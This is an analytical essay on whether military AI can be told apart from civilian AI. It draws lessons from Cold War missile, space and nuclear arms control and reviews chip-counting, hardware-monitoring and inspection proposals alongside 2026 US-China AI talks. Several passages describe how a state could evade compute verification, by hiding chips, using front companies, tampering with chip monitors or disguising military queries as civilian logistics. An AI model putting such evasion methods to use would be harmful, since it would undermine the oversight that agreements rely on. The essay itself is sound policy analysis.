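In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but intelligence analysts could not reliably tell military rockets from civilian ones because, according to a 1962 estimate, the two Soviet programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore asked to inspect civilian space-launch sites as well as missile sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

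In the late 1960s the armed forces began to move their missiles into silos, while space rockets stayed above ground and became larger to lift heavier loads. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two kinds of rocket apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in the SALT negotiations of the 1970s.

Other scholars credit better satellites, fear of nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis, or Soviet nuclear parity with the United States. Vaynman and Volpe answer the first point with the 1971 intelligence estimate, which attributed the change to the rockets and launch sites themselves. Fear of war was already strong in 1964, when the talks failed. Parity is harder to dismiss because it arrived at about the same time as the silos, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

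The two countries dug silos to protect their missiles from attack, not to reassure each other, but the silos also made the missiles recognisable as weapons. A government can therefore make its military technology easier to identify without meaning to, and without trusting its rival.

### Satellites and the Space Shuttle

Spacecraft became harder to tell apart over the same years. In the 1960s they had only a few uses, and American intelligence was good at working out what each Soviet satellite was for. A 1966 report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to conceal a programme to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections.

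In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with other craft. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The two governments tried to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused because they considered it civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to verify this.

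Inspections might have helped, but by then the American armed forces relied on satellites to find targets and guide weapons, and commercial satellites served industries such as shipping. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose information and so create "an unacceptable risk". Inspecting a data centre that companies share with an army would raise the same objection.

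Poor relations between the two countries for much of this period cannot fully explain why they failed to agree about ambiguous spacecraft, because they did agree about recognisable missiles. They signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, during the first round of anti-satellite talks, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, at the time of the third. The comparison is weaker for the 1980s, because Reagan announced a programme of missile defences, partly in space, in 1983. His officials had other reasons to avoid limits in space, and the difficulty of checking compliance was a convenient objection.

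The Shuttle is also a rare documented case of a government fearing that a rival could use civilian technology as a weapon. Soviet officials worried that it could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. American officials worried that Soviet craft would destroy American ones while pretending to dock. Neither fear led to an attack, and the Shuttle flew until 2011.

### Nuclear plants and inspections

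Nuclear technology stayed ambiguous because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a plant that reprocesses used fuel can extract plutonium for weapons. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1967 an American official explained that governments could often find another country's nuclear facilities themselves, but usually could not tell what went on inside without an inspection. An analyst looking at a satellite picture of a data centre is in almost exactly the same position.

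The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with this by banning only the weapons. Countries without them could still make nuclear fuel if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it was for peaceful use. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could accept such inspections because the inspections reveal little beyond the nuclear industry. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but did not mention wider military risks. They also thought inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

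This explanation is plausible, but the treaty also suited the two strongest countries, which wanted to stop others from getting the bomb and pressed weaker countries to join. It did not require the two to open their own weapons programmes to inspectors. If the United States and China agreed to limit military AI, each would have to restrain itself and admit inspectors from its main rival. The missile and anti-satellite talks are a closer comparison because both superpowers had to accept limits.

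*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, concludes that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear matters, and to keep cooperating, when cheating is hard to conceal, when they do not think it matters who gains more, and when policymakers look far ahead. The last two conditions have nothing to do with inspection. Making military AI easier to recognise would make cheating harder to conceal, but it would not help if both governments care a great deal about who is ahead.

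Ambiguity can even help to end a nuclear dispute. Pauly's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that a government caught working towards a bomb finds it easier to stop if it can deny that it ever started. Because its plants have a peaceful use, it can give in to foreign pressure without admitting at home that it sought a bomb. A government that agreed to move military work out of a commercial data centre could similarly insist that none had ever taken place there.

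### Did nuclear capability make rivals hostile?

Countries' failure to agree on limits for a technology is poor evidence that they suspect each other. No treaty limits motor vehicles, but governments seldom treat a rival's car factories as an arms programme. A better test of whether ambiguity itself causes alarm is how countries treated neighbours and rivals that could have built a nuclear bomb.

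The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is producing the enriched uranium or plutonium. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) identifies about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries since the 1940s. A foreign government that learned of such a plant had good reason to worry, but 23 of those countries never built a bomb. The ten that did include South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

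Fuhrmann tested how relations between rivals changed when one of them acquired this capability. Fuhrmann measured relations between pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 by how similarly they voted at the United Nations, and compared the change in pairs where one country acquired a plant with the change in similar pairs where neither did. If the country was not racing to build a bomb, the two rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike, and this lasted for at least six years. If it was racing, they became 10 to 32 per cent less alike. Countries that did not race also had fewer international crises, while those that did ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

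On this evidence, a technology with both civilian and military uses does not automatically make rivals more hostile, and their beliefs about its purpose matter a great deal. But Fuhrmann classified the programmes with hindsight, whereas governments at the time had to guess their purpose. The cause may also run the other way, since worsening relations with a rival give a country more reason to race for a bomb.

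Countries can also vote alike at the United Nations without trusting each other. Fuhrmann's explanation is that a country gains influence when others fear what it could build. In the early 2000s, before North Korea had tested a bomb, its officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen the country's deterrent. A secret Brazilian government document from 1978 said that the ability to make nuclear weapons increased the country's bargaining power. Rivals may have become more accommodating towards such countries because they were more afraid of them.

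*Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) used event data (records of individual actions between governments) to count American offers of cooperation. Countries that openly ran laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants received more offers. Countries that tried to keep such plants secret received fewer, and this was also true of larger pilot plants.

The result for open plants seems to contradict the idea that ambiguity breeds hostility. However, Mattiacci and colleagues suggest that the offers may have been meant to stop those countries from building weapons, in which case American officials were friendly because they were worried. The comparison between open and secret plants also does not quite fit data centres, which are in plain view even when their military work is secret.

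In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark examined data on military and bargaining outcomes and found that the ability to make bomb material invites coercion and does not deter attack. This conflicts with Fuhrmann's findings on deterrence, but not necessarily with the study of American offers, since a worried government can threaten a country and offer it a deal at the same time.

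None of these studies isolates the effect of ambiguity. When a country opens an enrichment plant, it becomes more capable and its intentions become harder to judge, so its rivals may be reacting to either change. A cleaner test would compare two countries with equally dangerous plants, only one of which could convincingly show what its plant was for.

### Which nuclear programmes came under attack

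Foreign forces attacked the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and about 2012, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Most of these attacks happened during wars. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) counted only two in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

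A peaceful purpose did not protect nuclear sites from attack. Osiraq was attacked even though France had supplied it for peaceful use only and it was under IAEA safeguards, which should have made it difficult for Iraq to use for weapons. In the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr nuclear plant, which was being built to make electricity, as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

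*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Three things made this more likely: the two countries had fought before, the owner of the facilities was highly autocratic, and the two countries' foreign policy interests differed. The estimated effect of past fighting was 2.8 times its standard error, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. Other researchers reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same figure, but this doesn't show whether a different method would give the same result.

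Israel bombed Iraq's reactor but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. Both programmes were ambiguous, so ambiguity cannot explain the difference, but a history of hostility can. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, while Algeria had never fought a major war with it. The same explanation fits Washington's lack of alarm about Taiwan's chip industry.

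The statistical study found little sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred attackers. But in the 1980s India planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called off the raid at the last minute, partly because officials expected other countries to condemn it. Those countries might have reacted less harshly if the plant had been openly military.

An attack can also push an ambiguous programme towards weapons. An analysis in the Belfer Center's journal *International Security* argues that the raid on Osiraq led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more determination. Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted that effort.

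In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities less likely than most news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. In 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other directly for the first time, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The forecast eventually failed, but at least for Israel, direct fighting came before the bombing, which fits the reasoning behind the forecast.

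The United States and China have the risk factors too. They fought each other in Korea, their interests differ, and China is autocratic. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration seriously considered attacking or sabotaging China's nuclear plants, and decided against it. But the statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to how either country would treat the other's data centres today.

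### How far the comparison with AI holds

The forecast that governments will fail to limit military AI has less support in Vaynman and Volpe's data than it seems to. Their dataset leaves out methods of production, components such as microprocessors, and technologies such as electricity that only support weapons or make them work better. In their conclusion they describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, so a general-purpose model in a data centre resembles the technologies they excluded at least as much as the weapons they studied.

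They write that including those technologies would have made their theory look stronger, since most are both ambiguous and widely used and no treaty limits them. They left the technologies out partly because states have little to gain from limiting them. This is also a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about AI. The lack of a treaty on electricity does not show whether countries could have verified compliance with one, or whether power stations made them suspicious of one another.

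The forecast is better supported for AI that is part of a weapon. The data include drones since 2006 and cyber weapons, and attempts to limit them failed. For technologies like these, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which others could observe, but not their possession. The drawback is that other countries can respond to a violation only after the damage has happened.

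Distinguishability is also less permanent than the forecast implies. It changed for four of the 24 technologies. Rockets and firearms became easier to identify as military, while spacecraft and drones became harder. Governments' choices about where to put their missiles helped make rockets easier to identify. Commercial competition helped make drones harder to identify by making small ones cheap and common.

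Military AI could also become easier or harder to tell apart from civilian AI. If armies ran their models at separate, purpose-built sites to protect their data, foreign analysts could more easily identify some of the military computing, as they did with silos. The US Army's plan to put commercial data centres on its bases makes this harder. But analysts would learn less from separate sites than they did from silos, because an army could still use commercial data centres unnoticed, whereas turning space rockets into a missile force would take a lot of visible work.

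## How a state could show that its AI is civilian

A country that wanted to prove that its data centres were civilian would have to let its rival examine them, and the rival might learn much else in the process. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American intelligence officers used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of monitoring a state closely enough to show that it is keeping its promise without revealing so much that its security is threatened.

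If a commercial data centre lends 5,000 of its 100,000 chips to the army, what an inspector can find out depends on their level of access.

| What the inspector can examine | What it reveals about military use | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips and the site's power supply | Almost nothing, though large training runs may show up | The size of the site |
| Electrical or software readings from each server | Whether the chips are training or running models | How busy the site is and some hints about methods |
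| The model's weights | Perhaps whether someone has adapted it to military tasks | The company's most valuable trade secret |
| Users' questions and the model's answers | Most military use | Military plans and customers' private data |

Reading the questions put to the AI and its answers would come closest to showing whether it is civilian, but they include the army's plans for moving troops, so no army would allow it. Counting chips would do the owner little harm but prove almost nothing. An agreement is possible only if some level of access lets the rival learn enough while harming the owner less than the reassurance is worth.

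### Separate sites for military computing

A government could move all its military computing to dedicated sites, declare their locations, and open only its commercial data centres to inspectors. A rival could then estimate the military's computing power from the size of the declared sites, much as it once counted missile silos, and the inspectors would find few military secrets. Separation therefore eases both the ambiguity between civilian and military computing and the trade-off between transparency and security.

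India agreed to a similar separation for nuclear power. Under a 2006 plan negotiated with the United States, it would open 14 of its 22 reactors to international inspectors and keep the other eight closed. Critics objected that imported fuel for the open reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. This problem is worse for AI, because a company could train a model in an inspected data centre and the army could copy the finished weights to a closed one. Separation would show roughly how much computing power an army has for running its models, but not how good the models are.

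Keeping military computing on separate, declared sites would be expensive. Suppose an army needs 5,000 chips in an ordinary week and 20,000 in a crisis. On a shared site, it can take over the other 15,000 from commercial customers when a crisis comes. On its own site, it has to buy all 20,000 and leave three quarters of them idle most of the time. Declaring a site would also reveal a target to an enemy, though it might make the commercial sites safer if the enemy believed the declaration.

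A government could cheat by leaving some military work in a commercial data centre under a front company's name, so inspectors would still have to check what commercial customers were doing. It could also keep its promise until a crisis and then seize the commercial chips.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have proposed such a separation, and the US Army's plans for its bases go in the opposite direction.

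### Counting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. A government might claim that it owns no more than two million advanced chips, that nobody in a certain building is training a large model, or that nobody in that building works for the army. The methods researchers have proposed can test the first two claims far better than the third.

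Inspectors would start by comparing the number of chips that factories have made with the number that owners declare. Even a 2 per cent error in the count for a country with five million H100s could let it hide 100,000 of them, more than three times the number needed for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a hundred days.

Any official count would already leave out the restricted chips that SemiAnalysis believes have reached China. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they may now buy, because China is trying to build its own supply. Outsiders would find that supply harder to count.

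A country hiding chips would also need somewhere to put them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites manufacturers that sell data centres as factory-built modules. A government could install such modules in a warehouse or a tunnel, but it would still have to power them and get rid of their heat.

### Checking what the chips run

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check training without publishing the model. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The owner would keep records of every training run, and an inspector could later pick some chips and test whether the snapshots matched the records.

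Inspectors would not have to check many chips. If 5 per cent of the chips on a site are breaking the rules, 59 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. If each check detects a violation only one time in ten, inspectors need about 600. However, if the checks cannot distinguish violations from permitted work at all, no number is enough. Checks for military use have this problem, since the experiments described earlier distinguished training from inference but not military from civilian use.

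Other proposals build the monitoring into the hardware. Petrie (2024) designed a firmware update that would disable a chip unless it had a current licence from a regulator. Petrie thought existing chips could support this within a year, but an owner with the right equipment might defeat it by tampering with the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a second processor that monitors the chip, with both inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. The design would be open source, so both sides could examine it. The paper describes the task as "technically challenging".

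Governments may also distrust the monitoring device. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. A device that an American company installed to report on Chinese computing would raise much more suspicion.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore combines six layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device that inspectors attach to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, independently of the others, the cheat would escape all six one time in 64. But the three technical layers would all miss a data centre that inspectors did not know about, which would raise the chance of escape to one in eight. Engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices,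 and such a system would also need protections against abuse, according to the working paper.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that much of the best verification technology does not exist yet and suggests that governments could compensate by allowing more access, such as physical inspections. This is reasonable if both governments badly want an agreement. But it brings back the original trade-off, because inspectors who walk around a data centre learn more than they would from a device that reports only whether a rule has been broken.

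Even a sealed machine that read every question users put to a model, and reported to the inspector only whether any were military, might miss military work. An army could ask the model to plan deliveries from a warehouse to 40 shops, and keep a private list showing that the warehouse is a port and the shops are battalions. The request would look like ordinary civilian logistics. Some tasks, such as recognising tanks in photographs, are harder to disguise, but much of what armies want from a general model is planning, summarising and writing software.

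### The argument that AI cannot be verified

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons states will find AI harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Other reasons include the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses, the low cost of entry, and AI's combination of economic and military advantages. The paper describes AI development as a tragedy in which every participant does better by going ahead, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back.

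Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence. Within two years, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands, despite international talks about controlling such weapons. This shows how fast armies adopt a useful weapon in wartime, but it is weak evidence about verification because the two countries had not agreed to limit drones, so there was nothing to verify.

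The more important disagreement is about what states want. If a state always does better by going ahead, it will cheat whenever it can, and verification has to be nearly perfect. In Jervis's Stag Hunt, where states arm only because they doubt each other, verification can be much less reliable. A state that will hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure its rival will too needs only enough evidence to pass that threshold. Dasdan cites Jervis in support of the first model, but Jervis used both. Which one fits the United States and China depends on whether each would rather share a limit or win the race, and American officials often talk as though they would rather win.

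Governments have also accepted less than certainty before. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, inspectors could ignore an army that borrowed 500 chips to summarise reports. They would have to notice if it took control of half the country's computing power, but that would be easier to detect because it would disrupt thousands of customers.

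For a shared data centre, the most important claim is that none of its work is military, and the sceptics are right that a state cannot prove this. No proposed method could do so without reading what the users write, and even that might not be enough. The sceptics are much less convincing about large training runs and large stocks of chips, because these leave physical traces. A country may therefore be able to prove how much it has built, but not its purpose.

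### Limits on conduct

States can also agree not to use AI in certain ways, without restricting the technology itself. Hickey suggests "red lines" for military competition in AI, along with limits on particular weapon platforms, which outsiders can recognise more easily than AI models.

In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites. The agreement requires no inspections and does not depend on whether a plant is civilian. The United States and China could likewise promise not to attack each other's data centres and exchange lists of them. This would make a surprise attack on the data centres a little less likely, but it would reveal nothing about what they do, and a country that had decided on war might ignore the promise.

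Agreements about conduct in cyberspace have a mixed record. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

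The most prominent limit on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them, according to the White House. Both governments have good reason to keep this promise, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war. But other countries could not see whether an officer had weighed a computer's advice or simply approved it.

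An army could follow the wording of such a rule while defeating its purpose. AI reportedly helped pick out about 1,000 targets in one day of the war with Iran. One officer reviewing them all for 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves much room for interpretation. Hickey also notes that the major powers disagree about how to define such weapons.

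### What companies can show on their own

A company's rules for its customers are the simplest signal, since they are public and free to read. They are also easy to change. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic kept its rules, and the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers. A foreign government could reasonably treat such rules as evidence about the company's values but should not count on them to restrain the military of the company's home country.

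Removing a dangerous ability from a model should be more convincing, because outsiders can test the result. When the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it left out material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one still made about five sixths of the gain it would have made with that material.

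Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, which let American officials run the test on their own computers without asking anyone in China for access. They could check this one claim without a trade-off between detection and disclosure because the weights were already public.

The tests cannot show whether other versions of the model exist. Moonshot presumably had a version trained with the missing material, since it reported a score of 90.5 per cent, and outsiders cannot know what happened to that version. The Chinese army could also try to put the material back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered information about biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted attempts to restore it with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text). But they could still use the information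 when someone supplied it along with the question, and an army with its own hackers could supply plenty of material about hacking.

An American analyst could fairly conclude that Moonshot wants to limit what criminals do with its product, but that the product is far better at hacking than its predecessor. The analyst could not infer much about the Chinese government's intentions from either conclusion. A government planning cyberattacks would also have reasons to let companies keep such skills from the public, since foreign hackers might use them against it.

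In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

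These arrangements show that a company can let outsiders work inside it and publish what they find, which matters for any future system of inspection. But they would prove much less to Beijing about military use. METR's staff look for dangers in the models, so they might have no reason to investigate who the customers are. Most of Anthropic's employees can't see what a government customer does with a model on a classified network, so giving outsiders the same access as those employees would not reveal it. A Chinese official reading a report with a redacted paragraph could not tell whether the redaction hid a training method or a defence contract.

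Nationality is also a problem. Chinese officials would have little more reason to trust an American nonprofit like METR than an American company, and the US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors replace METR. Inspectors from a country that both sides trusted might be acceptable, but they would need a mandate to look for military work, which METR does not have.

### Talks between the United States and China

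The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but the talks do not cover which data centres are civilian. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials also see the talks as a way for Washington to learn about these, they have a good reason to disclose little.

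China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Those negotiations mostly deal with issues such as tariffs and investment, so they are unlikely to settle limits on military computing.

Later that month Xi visited Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both points but calls the technology artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They made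 no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each could then learn how the other looks for dangerous abilities, and neither would have to hand over a model. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

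The incident channel is for warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still help in a crisis, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's networks and officials had to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either side could use it to ask about a suspicious data centre.

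The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the most direct statement about military AI, but the two sides described it differently. Besides the broad rule that humans should take part in every military decision involving AI, Bessent gave a narrower one, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target during a small raid would break the broad rule but might not break the narrower one.

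The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, which could mean a military rule or only a general principle. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

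As of early December, neither the United States nor China had announced any plan to declare military data centres, count chips jointly or admit inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have tariffs and the expiring trade truce to discuss.
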